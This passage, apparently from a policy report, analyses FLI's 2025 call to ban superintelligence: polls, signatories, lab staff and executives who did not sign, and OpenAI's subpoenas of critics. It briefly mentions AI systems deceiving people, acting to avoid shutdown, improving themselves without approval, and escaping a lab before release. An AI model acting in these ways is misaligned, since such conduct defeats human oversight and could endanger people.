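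The other headline figure, 73% for robust regulation, is the share of respondents who supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 12% opposed. It comes from a separate set of questions in which respondents could support several approaches at once. In that set, 64% supported an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe. The share "not bought in" was also 64%, but that figure comes from a different question.

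These answers are less firm than they look. Regulating AI "like software", presumably a much lighter approach, was the third most popular option and finished ahead of the pause. It must therefore have had at least about 64% support, so more than a quarter of all respondents backed both. Many people seem to have approved of any kind of regulation the interviewers offered.

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of those who scored high, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored low. This doesn't necessarily mean that a better-informed public would be harder to win over, because the test included whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who know about these abilities are likely to worry more. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way, and made up 36% of the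 bought-in group.

### The claim that 95% don't want a race

In the press release, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and he repeated the number in his debate with Ball. He got it by subtracting from 100% the 5% of respondents who chose developing the technology as quickly as possible. If that is what a race means, the other 95% did not choose one.

The 95% is not a reliable measure of opposition to a race because it also includes the roughly 11% who would let companies proceed through normal business processes, the 16% whose answers the pollster called ambiguous, and the 4% who weren't sure. These three groups make up the 31% left after the 64% and the 5%. People who didn't choose the fastest option might also accept a competition between companies but prefer a somewhat slower one.

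FLI's press release also stretched the 5% by calling it support for "the current status quo of unregulated development", although those respondents had chosen a speed of development. Those who favoured normal business processes were arguably closer to endorsing the situation in 2025, when companies decided for themselves what to build and when to release it. Including them brings support for something like the status quo to about 16%. That is still a small minority, and 64% to 16% would have been a strong result for FLI to advertise without the 95%.

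### Independent polls

FLI said that its survey was, to its knowledge, the first large public one specifically about AGI and superintelligence, and encouraged independent researchers to run more. The other 2025 polls it cited asked about AI in general. In April, a Quinnipiac poll found that 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In March, YouGov found that 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race, far fewer than the two thirds in FLI's poll who called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The two results are consistent, since a person can think extinction is a good reason not to build it without expecting extinction to happen.

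By the autumn of 2026 pollsters had asked about bans directly. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, who had to choose between two policies in each question. In September Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill by Sanders and Casar. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the pace of AI more broadly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

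| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required safety standards or an outright ban | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% temporary ban, 17% no regulation |
| Data for Progress in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
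| AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for a ban was 68% in one poll and 21% in another. Part of the gap arises because the June question covered a ban on more powerful AI systems, a wider category than superintelligence. Most of it probably comes from the alternatives offered. When voters can only support or oppose a ban, most support it, which may be their way of asking for somebody to take charge. When required safety standards are also an option, they prefer standards by three to one. When the June poll offered only a temporary ban or no rules, 63% chose the ban.

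The AI Policy Institute has an interest in showing support for standards, but no obvious reason to make a ban look unpopular. Its *New Polling* describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and it has a sister organisation that lobbies. An independent poll from September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, had a similar result. It found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow AI development without stopping it.

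The FLI option that matches the statement would allow development only after the system is confirmed to be safe, which falls somewhere between a standard and a ban. Some people who chose it in 2025 would probably have chosen standards in 2026. Across all these polls, a solid majority favors slower development under government control, and about 80% in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Support for an outright ban is much less settled. None of the polls shows anything like the buy-in for building superintelligence that FLI's condition requires.

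### Whether any technology would have passed

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met FLI's two conditions. The commenter argued that new inventions, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, have always set off a moral panic, which is the opposite of public buy-in. They suspected that the conditions were an excuse to suppress publicly visible AI more or less indefinitely, until a secret military project or a Chinese one made it obvious that others had ignored the conditions.

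The history is roughly right. Nobody polled the public before selling the first cars, and safety rules came later. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark accepted that this approach had worked well for cars and fire. He argued that technology keeps getting more powerful, and that above some threshold mistakes become too dangerous for a society to rely on learning from them. Hydrogen bombs are above that threshold, so nobody may start plutonium research in a university laboratory just by promising to be careful. In his view, superintelligence is further above it, because some people would survive a nuclear war.

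Hydrogen bombs are an awkward example for FLI, however. The US government built them in secret and never asked for public consent. The rules that Tegmark praised keep them out of private hands while governments own thousands, much like the state monopoly that Ball fears. The example supports strict control, but it does not show that a dangerous technology has ever been held back until there was consensus and consent.

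The reply to the reader therefore depends on how likely extinction is. Ball said he had not seen persuasive evidence of a mechanism by which AI would cause it. But even a 0.01% chance, the figure he gave and later disowned, means about 800,000 expected deaths if extinction kills everyone. No drug regulator would accept that risk without a very large benefit. Ball does expect a large benefit from systems like his imagined GPT-7, and people who die of curable diseases while such systems are delayed count too. If the chance is over 90%, as Tegmark estimates, no such benefit would outweigh the risk, and it doesn't matter that cars would have failed FLI's test.

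### Whether the conditions could be met, and who would say so

The consensus condition could be met only if scientists can learn enough from weaker systems to trust a safety method on a stronger one. Mowshowitz's narrow reading of the ban would allow this research up to the last significant step. That step is difficult because a method that works on systems less capable than their overseers may fail on one that can outwit them. If the method can't be tested safely on such a system, scientists would need a theory good enough to replace the test, as reactor engineers have. Tegmark evidently thinks superintelligence can be built safely, since he spoke of doing so in 20 years rather than three. Ball thinks some building is unavoidable, and on present knowledge he is probably right that experiments of some kind would have to come first.

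Public buy-in depends partly on scientific consensus. If scientists agreed, and everyone in FLI's poll who was waiting for confirmation believed them, support would reach about 50%. Adding everyone whose answer was ambiguous would bring it to about two thirds. It could go much higher only if the 30% who said "never" changed their minds. Some of their objections have nothing to do with safety. Tegmark said that some signers feared workers would come to depend on handouts, and that religious leaders worried about human dignity. Only the buy-in condition in the statement gives people with such objections a say.

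Public buy-in can also be manipulated. Kokotajlo remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let it build the technology. FLI did not say whether buy-in produced by a company's advertising would count. It also did not say which public it meant, and its poll covered only Americans, although a superintelligence would affect people everywhere.

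Poll respondents ranked international scientific organisations first among those who should decide, with national regulators a close second and the companies that develop the technology fourth. One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, which would limit how far an announced consensus could move public opinion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up to report what researchers agree on, is a model for establishing scientific consensus. There is no equivalent for public buy-in, and polls are a poor substitute because changing the answer options can move support for a ban from 21% to 68%.

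Ball reminded Tegmark that the American founders distrusted raw democratic impulse and put deliberative bodies between the public and the law. A legislature is the obvious body to play that role here. If the prohibition were a law, the legislature that passed it would also have to repeal it, so lawmakers would decide whether scientists agreed and the public approved. They could lift the ban even if neither condition had been met, unless they had written FLI's conditions into a treaty or a constitution.

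## Who signed, and what a broad list of names can show

The Future of Life Institute could not write its conditions into law, so in October 2025 it sought signatures from groups that seldom sign anything together. In its newsletter, it asked who would have predicted that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice would sign the same letter.

### The groups on the list

FLI put three AI scientists at the top of the page: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Andrew Yao, another Turing Award winner, signed from Tsinghua University in Beijing. His name is useful to FLI because opponents of a ban often object that China would carry on regardless. His signature shows that the worry isn't confined to the West, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

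FLI advertised five Nobel laureates at the launch and eight by the end of the month. Besides Hinton, the first five were the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the Peace Prize in 2017. (The campaign won the prize, so counting Fihn as a laureate is generous.)

The national security figures who signed include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, both from the American right, also signed. According to Castanet, the organisers were trying to appeal to Donald Trump's movement while his staff wanted fewer limits on AI. Semafor counted Bannon among the Trump supporters who were already uneasy about the technology.

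Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, signed alongside two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The business leaders who signed include Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson. Other signatories include the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musicians will.i.am, Grimes and Kate Bush, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Some signatories have closer ties to the AI industry than their professions suggest. Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board until the upheaval of 2023, and will.i.am uses AI to make music.

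The list is weaker among people who currently hold power. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, cited Bannon, Mullen and Rice as a sign of political momentum in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026). None of the three held office when they signed, and all seven members of Congress whom FLI counted were former members. Several sitting British and European parliamentarians signed, but the names FLI promoted included few American politicians with a vote on the matter. Former officials risk less by signing, so their support is weak evidence of what their successors would do.

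### Social permission and common knowledge

FLI's Anthony Aguirre has said that a list like this can give people "social permission." Someone who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet because the worry sounds eccentric, and may feel freer to voice it once a person they respect has done so. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* addressed the same obstacle. Its preamble said that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help.

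FLI used the term "common knowledge" in the 2025 preamble, which is different from a widely held opinion. Suppose ten engineers at a firm about to open a new bridge each privately think it is unsafe. Each will object at Monday's meeting only if they expect at least four others to object too, because a lone objector might lose their job. Each sees nine silent colleagues and assumes they are satisfied, so nobody objects.

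Now suppose someone surveys the ten engineers and emails each of them the result privately. Every engineer who reads it learns that all ten have doubts. But Anna doesn't know whether Ben has read his email. If he hasn't, he still thinks he is alone and will stay quiet. Even if he has, he may not know whether she has read hers. She could reasonably decide to wait. If the firm's safety officer instead reads the result aloud to all ten in one room, Anna knows that Ben heard it and that Ben knows she did. The engineers have the same opinion of the bridge in all three cases, but only in the last can each expect the others to speak.

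A public list does roughly what the safety officer does, if many people see it and know that others have seen it. A worried official can learn from FLI's poll that 64% of Americans share her worry, but not which of her colleagues would admit to it in public, as the signers already have.

The example also helps explain why FLI wanted variety as well as numbers. In practice, it matters to people who the four others are. A conservative radio listener may care much more that Beck is worried than that Hinton is. Kim, as president of the National Association of Evangelicals, can make it safer for pastors to voice concern in a way that no number of professors could.

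### What the names are evidence of

The signatures show that some people on the American left and right, and in science, the military and churches, oppose a rush toward superintelligence, but not how common that view is in any of those groups. FLI chose whom to approach, and the list leaves out everyone who declined. An organisation with enough contacts could probably assemble a similarly varied list for many causes.

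Surveys are better evidence on that question, and they mostly support FLI. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that such AI should not be built until it is controllable, according to Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*. The institute campaigns for oversight, but academic researchers found a similar pattern in seven countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that political ideology did not affect how strongly people supported AI regulation, while seeing AI as a high risk did. But respondents were asked only whether AI "requires regulation", a much milder proposition than a ban.

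People can also agree on a policy more easily than on whom they trust to carry it out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris or Trump would do better on AI regulation. Among Democrats, 73% chose Harris, compared with 8% of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. That was the smallest gap on any issue in the survey, but it was small only by comparison with immigration, inflation and the economy, where the gaps were about ten points wider. If one party adopted the prohibition as its own, the agreement that FLI found might not last.

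The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. It argued that this breadth shows that "opinions are changing", since critics used to dismiss superintelligence for its lack of mainstream support. The list is a good reply to those critics, but it is poor evidence of change, because FLI's 2023 letter made a different demand and FLI may have approached different people. Bannon, for example, could have held the same view for years without anyone asking him to sign.

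The signatures also don't make it more likely that superintelligence is coming soon. Hardin's press release claimed that leading experts believe such systems are less than ten years away. Nolan reported that there is no consensus on when or whether superintelligence will arrive, and that some experts doubt current methods can produce it. Adding names doesn't settle this, because the signers did not reach their views independently. If Branson is worried because Hinton is worried, his signature adds no evidence beyond Hinton's. The technical case depends on the arguments of a few hundred people who study AI, and an opponent has to answer those arguments regardless of who else finds them convincing.

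### What the signers agreed on

The signers gave different reasons, some of which imply different policies. Russell asked for adequate safety measures, which a company could in principle provide. Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that we could neither understand nor control. If so, no honest scientific consensus could ever lift the ban. Moore called creating such machines dangerous, immoral and completely unnecessary, and better engineering would not remove the last two objections. Kim wanted "clear and morally informed parameters", so he seems to accept that someone might build superintelligence properly. In Hardin's release, Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements, and said that this is what the big companies mean by superintelligence, though the preamble clearly means something else.

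People can sign an open letter without agreeing with all of it. For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails asking early signers of FLI's 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and several did not think it was the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he disagreed with almost every line, and another signer had not read the whole letter. Most signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

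The paper was coursework without peer review, and people who answer such emails may differ from those who don't. Still, the respondents approved how the students represented them, and signers have little reason to invent disagreement with a letter that carries their name. The 2025 statement is much shorter, at 30 words, so its signers had fewer lines to object to. They could still disagree about what it meant, and the quotations in the press release suggest that they did.

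In March 2026 four of the signers, Bannon, Beck, Russell and Bengio, backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a more specific set of 34 principles that FLI helped to coordinate. It also has the support of the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, an American labour federation, and of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. According to TAG24, the measures include mandatory labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The declaration is evidence that the coalition can agree on concrete rules for existing products, which do not require the signers to settle who would enforce a worldwide prohibition.

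### Celebrities, hype and the unheeded letter

Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* calls the signers "a ragtag group of public figures." A prince and a pop star know nothing about controlling AI, so their opinions should count for nothing on the statement's condition about scientific consensus. But the statement also requires public buy-in, and on that condition they have the same standing as any other member of the public. They also help make the statement common knowledge, since Prince Harry reaches a larger audience than Yao does.

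The celebrities on FLI's list brought it more attention but obscured its most knowledgeable signers. Nolan's headline put Prince Harry, Branson and Bannon ahead of the "AI godfathers", and Castanet's named only Harry and Meghan. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have taken the statement for a celebrity cause.

Another worry is that warnings about superintelligence advertise the companies trying to build it. Castanet reported that these companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which helps sell them. It also reported that mathematicians had recently ridiculed an OpenAI researcher for claiming that ChatGPT had worked out unsolved problems when it had only found existing solutions. Max Tegmark agreed that much is overhyped but said AI had still advanced much faster over four years than most people predicted.

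His reply defends the forecast but not the letter, which could feed the hype even if he is right about progress. A better defence is that the letter calls for governments to ban the product. A company might welcome a statement that its technology is as dangerous as nuclear war, as Meyer suspected in 2023, but it has much less to gain from a call to ban what it has promised investors. The hype charge does apply to the press release's "less than ten years", which repeats the labs' timetable with more confidence than the evidence supported.

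Futurism, a technology news site, criticised the letter for a related reason, arguing that AI doesn't have to reach superintelligence to cause chaos, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*. That is true, and the statement would do nothing about chatbots that harm children today. A longer text could have covered present harms, but fewer people would probably have signed it. The March 2026 declaration partly addressed those harms.

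The most awkward precedent for FLI is the 2023 letter, which the labs ignored. The organisers answered that the matter had become more urgent and that polls showed public scepticism, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. But greater urgency doesn't make another letter more effective. A better answer is that hardly any of the 2023 signers who replied to the MIT students had expected the labs to stop. One of them, the Canadian neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies cover for being cautious and believed they had slowed down somewhat, though he admitted that nobody could know.

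The 2023 letters drew attention, but it is less clear whether that attention had any effect. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the CAIS extinction statement was apparently the most successful of these efforts at reaching the press and the public, yet there is little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. The paper attributes this to the message, arguing that an appeal to extinction may not be a viable way to mobilise people.

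### Whether endorsements change minds

Experiments on AI opinions suggest that the content of a message matters more than its source. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans short texts about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, a negative text lowered people's view of that effect by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a news outlet. Negative texts also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by about five points. The source affected only one of the many outcomes measured, which was how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it.

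The texts were about energy use rather than extinction, and neither messenger was famous or partisan. Voters often take cues from politicians on their own side, so Bannon might persuade his audience where an unnamed scientist could not.

Signers' arguments had little effect on specialists in one 2025 study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* AI experts read short texts on AI safety and liked an excerpt by Russell, one of the signers, best. After the readings, their concern rose only slightly, too little to distinguish from chance.

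People new to the subject are easier to persuade. At a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, organisers surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development causes extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried, and the survey measured opinions right after the event, so the effect may have faded. Attending an evening of argument is also a far stronger influence than reading a list of names.

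These studies measured private belief, which doesn't change in the bridge example, so none of them tested FLI's theory. A proper test would show some participants the list, then ask how many of their colleagues they think share the worry and whether they would raise it at work or with their member of Congress.

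## The company leaders who did not sign

FLI's Max Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all major AI developers in the United States but did not expect them to sign, according to CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. None of them did. He mentioned the letters when a reporter asked whether he had contacted Elon Musk again, and he did not say who else received one or whether anybody answered. His word is the only evidence for the letters, but the claim is modest and any recipient could have contradicted it. He told CBS News that he felt for the executives, who were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they could not bring themselves to stop.

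### Which leaders were missing

Reporters noticed the missing signatures on the first day. Harrison Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* listed Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman and David Sacks among those who had not signed. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and did not run an AI lab.

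Gizmodo named the same five men and reported that FLI had published earlier remarks by them with its statement, although none of them had signed it. The reporters therefore probably took their list from FLI. That list leaves out Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who also did not sign.

Altman's remark came from a 2015 blog post, written the year he co-founded OpenAI, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* left out "probably" when it quoted the sentence, which made him sound more certain than he had been. Anyone skimming the page could also have mistaken his warning for an endorsement of the statement.

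Harrison Dupré found Altman's silence striking because he had signed similar letters before. But Altman had signed the extinction statement, which made no demands of the labs, and not FLI's pause letter. Musk had signed the pause letter, so his position is the one that changed, at least on paper.

### FLI's count by company

Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted the signatures from current employees of eight AI companies for its AI Safety Index, which grades the companies' safety practices. The count excludes former employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo.

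| Company | Current staff who signed | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | nobody |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | nobody |
| OpenAI | 4 | nobody |
| Meta | 0 | nobody |
| xAI | 0 | nobody |
| DeepSeek | 0 | nobody |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | nobody |
| Z.ai | no number given | chief executive signed |

This settles whether Hassabis and Zuckerberg signed, which the reporters had left open. It doesn't cover Suleyman, because FLI did not count Microsoft, so the press reports are the only evidence that he didn't sign.

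FLI did not explain whom it meant by "corporate leadership", so a chief scientist or a co-founder without a management job might or might not count. The staff figures are also minimums, since FLI presumably could not match signers to a company if they had not named an employer. Even so, 15 people is a tiny share of the thousands who work at the three companies. The difference between Anthropic's six and OpenAI's four is too small to mean anything.

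### Zhang Peng

Among the chief executives, only Zhang Peng signed. He founded and runs the Chinese lab Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. (FLI lists him as Peng Zhang.) Tegmark mentioned writing only to American developers, so it isn't clear how Zhang came to sign.

He had signed an earlier statement calling for limits on AI. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists him among the signatories of the group's March 2024 Beijing statement. That statement proposed red lines for AI, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Tegmark and Labenz worried about this kind of self-improvement.

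Z.ai kept building models, releasing GLM-4.7 in December 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026, and went public in Hong Kong between the two releases. Whether this is consistent with Zhang's signature depends on the meaning of "development". On Mowshowitz's narrow reading, Zhang did not break a promise, because neither model came close to outperforming all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. If the word covers all work towards superintelligence, his company was doing what he had asked governments to prohibit. The signature does not show which reading he had in mind.

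He also had less to lose than Altman or Amodei. Z.ai trailed the leading American labs, so a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence would have stopped them first. Signing still took some independence, since no one at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud signed.

### The staff who signed

At the launch, TIME found one current OpenAI employee on the list, Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff. FLI later counted four, so either the other three signed after the launch or TIME missed them. Anthony Aguirre had told TIME that he expected more people to sign. "The beliefs are already there," he said, adding that people did not feel free to state them.

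Gao had made his view public before the statement came out. In *Safety researchers should take public stance*, an online discussion from 2025, lab employees debated whether they should say openly that AI development ought to stop. Gao is almost certainly the person who wrote that he had been "repeatedly loud and explicit" on the subject, since the next participant replies to "Leo". He thought that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and he wished that people could coordinate not to do it. This is close to FLI's demand, though he expressed a wish rather than calling for a prohibition.

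The participants' arguments are the best evidence of how employees weighed taking a public stand. But the participants were not discussing FLI's statement, so their arguments are not reasons for or against signing it.

An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The employee was about 70% confident that halting all progress in AI capabilities for a few decades would be a substantial improvement, and would probably have preferred to slow development by a factor of five to ten. They still considered their work at Anthropic good on balance because it gave the company more influence, but would probably have quit if large fractions of other labs' staff had felt the same way and acted on it. Race pressure apparently affects individual employees as well as companies.

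Another participant was happy to speed up AI at OpenAI and opposed any ban or pause on AI or AGI, partly because it would deprive people of benefits and partly because chips would pile up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI when it ended. Yet this person would "happily support" banning dangerous superintelligence in advance, though they thought the odds were tiny that it would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades. As Mowshowitz reads FLI's statement, someone with these views could sign it and continue the same work.

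A researcher at Google DeepMind made the main case against speaking out. The researcher thought a ban was politically unachievable and would probably be badly run if enacted, and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce the speaker's influence over safety inside the company. Staff generally need the company's permission to talk to journalists on the record, and someone who used an interview to denounce the race would probably not get it again. An employee might risk being fired only by continuing against instructions. The researcher asked readers not to assume corruption when disagreement was also a plausible explanation.

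In reply, a writer whose book argues for a global ban said that policymakers were confused about whether the danger was real, partly because people at the labs never said that the world would be better off without the race. The writer argued that if even 12 respected people at a single lab said so, it could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and in time might let the heads of the labs say it too. The DeepMind researcher doubted that more than 50 lab employees would ever say so publicly.

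FLI's 15 fits that guess, although the book's author wanted signers to say "please shut everyone down including me" and FLI's statement asked for less. No company came near 12. The exchange adds another reason for silence to FLI's theory of common knowledge. In the bridge example, the engineers stay silent only because each of them doubts the others, but the DeepMind researcher expected to lose influence by speaking, even if everybody knew who agreed.

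Companies differ in how much dissent they tolerate. The Anthropic employee regularly voiced such views internally and did not feel it hurt them socially, but would not have expected the same elsewhere. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote in October 2025 that the company had told its staff they were free to express their views on regulation, even when they disagreed with its position, as in the debate over California's SB 1047. Gao's signature is consistent with that account.

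### What the leaders said

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Musk are not known to have replied publicly to the statement. The critics Mowshowitz quoted in his collection of early objections were Ball and Krishnan, neither of whom ran a lab.

Around the time of the launch, Zuckerberg was claiming that superintelligence was "in sight", and Altman was calling OpenAI a "superintelligence research company". In November 2025, about two weeks after the launch, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them reliably. FLI's first condition is similar but applies to development. Under OpenAI's rule, a lab could train a superintelligence and experiment on it indefinitely, provided it did not release the system. The difference is large if a system could be dangerous before release, for example by escaping from the lab.

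Suleyman announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft in the same month. He promised a "humanist" superintelligence that would serve people and stay within limits rather than have unlimited autonomy. He did not commit to waiting for other scientists to agree that it was safe.

Amodei came closest to rejecting a prohibition outright. In January 2026 he wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology almost as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He was writing about powerful AI in general and did not mention FLI's statement. According to Notebookcheck, six months later he signed a call for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary.

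### The subpoenas

OpenAI also subpoenaed FLI in the weeks before the launch. Musk had sued to stop OpenAI from converting from a nonprofit-controlled company into a more conventional business. As part of its defence, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to groups that had criticised the plan. Tegmark personally received one in August 2025, and FLI received its own on 2 October, according to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. At least seven nonprofits reported receiving subpoenas, including Ekō, which ran the parallel petition for the statement.

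The San Francisco Standard had already reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Encode gave a fuller account in October, after the governor had signed the bill. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported Encode's accusation that OpenAI was using intimidation tactics. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home at dinnertime with a demand for his private messages to California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Legislators were still debating SB 53 at the time. Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to frighten its critics.

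FLI's comment was milder, with Aguirre telling Field that the subpoenas it received were "quite broad", like those to Encode and others, and that the institute remained focused on its mission. The accusation of retaliation came mostly from Calvin and from Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies.

Kwon gave OpenAI's side in a series of posts, which Mowshowitz reproduced at length and attacked in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funders, and that a safety organisation siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions". He said OpenAI wanted to know whether a commercial rival was behind it. He called a subpoena a routine step when an outside group joins a lawsuit, and said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers. He denied that the aim was to punish anyone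 over SB 53, which he said OpenAI had never opposed. He later gave much the same explanation for the other subpoenas, pointing to groups that had campaigned against the restructuring.

Kwon also published the demands sent to Encode, which are broader than his explanation. One of the nine requests was for any donations from Musk, and even Mowshowitz did not fault it. Another covered all of Encode's funding sources, with names, amounts and dates. A third covered every document about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Two requests named FLI, along with Musk, Meta and Zuckerberg. OpenAI asked about any coordination between FLI and Encode concerning the company, and for all their messages on the subject.

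Kwon replied that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down. Such disputes usually do go that way, but small organisations have to pay someone to negotiate. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the searches and legal fees would be expensive and that the demands would have a chilling effect. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. A judge in the Musk case had already complained in August about the scope of OpenAI's requests.

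Some OpenAI employees objected too. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that the subpoenas did not seem great. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports that he considered Musk "certainly out to get us" and wanted OpenAI to defend itself without becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

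Kwon's questions about money are more reasonable for FLI than for most other recipients. Musk had paid for the institute's first research grants and signed its best-known letter, so OpenAI had some basis for asking whether he was funding it again. It had much less basis for asking about the Midas Project, which took in under $75,000 the year before. Johnston denied any link to Musk. When Kwon suggested that the group had appeared suddenly after the lawsuit, Johnston answered that it was 19 months old and had said Musk managed xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison" (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*).

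OpenAI subpoenaed Tegmark about two months before the statement was published and FLI almost three weeks before, so it was not reacting to the publication. The company might have known that a statement was coming, since Tegmark wrote to the chief executives at some point beforehand, but nothing in Kwon's posts suggests that this mattered. But OpenAI was demanding documents from FLI in the same period in which Tegmark invited Altman to sign.

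OpenAI received little of what it wanted. Encode submitted a formal objection and withheld its private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon wrote that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of his questions unanswered. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI wanted either, but every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

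## What the missing signatures show

None of the six executives seems to have publicly explained why he didn't sign FLI's statement, so readers have to infer their reasons from other things they said and signed. Tegmark thinks the race has trapped them, and told CBS News that they feel "an irresistible pressure to keep going and not get overtaken by the other guy". If he is right, some of them would be glad if a government stopped all the companies at once. But an executive who thought the talk of extinction was nonsense wouldn't have signed either.

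### Four explanations

Some leaders may think the risk is small, in which case they would have no reason to sign. One would also expect them to avoid the subject of extinction and treat safety as a question of product quality.

Others may accept that the risk is serious and still want to build superintelligence, because they expect the benefits to be worth it or would rather control the first one than have someone else build it. Such leaders could sincerely warn about AI and make voluntary promises, but they would oppose any rule that could stop them, even if it stopped their rivals at the same time.

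A leader could also take the risk seriously but think a ban is the wrong way to address it. Dean Ball's fear of a single government-run laboratory is an objection of this kind. A leader who shared it would support other binding rules, could explain what was wrong with the proposed ban, and would refuse to sign even if every rival had signed.

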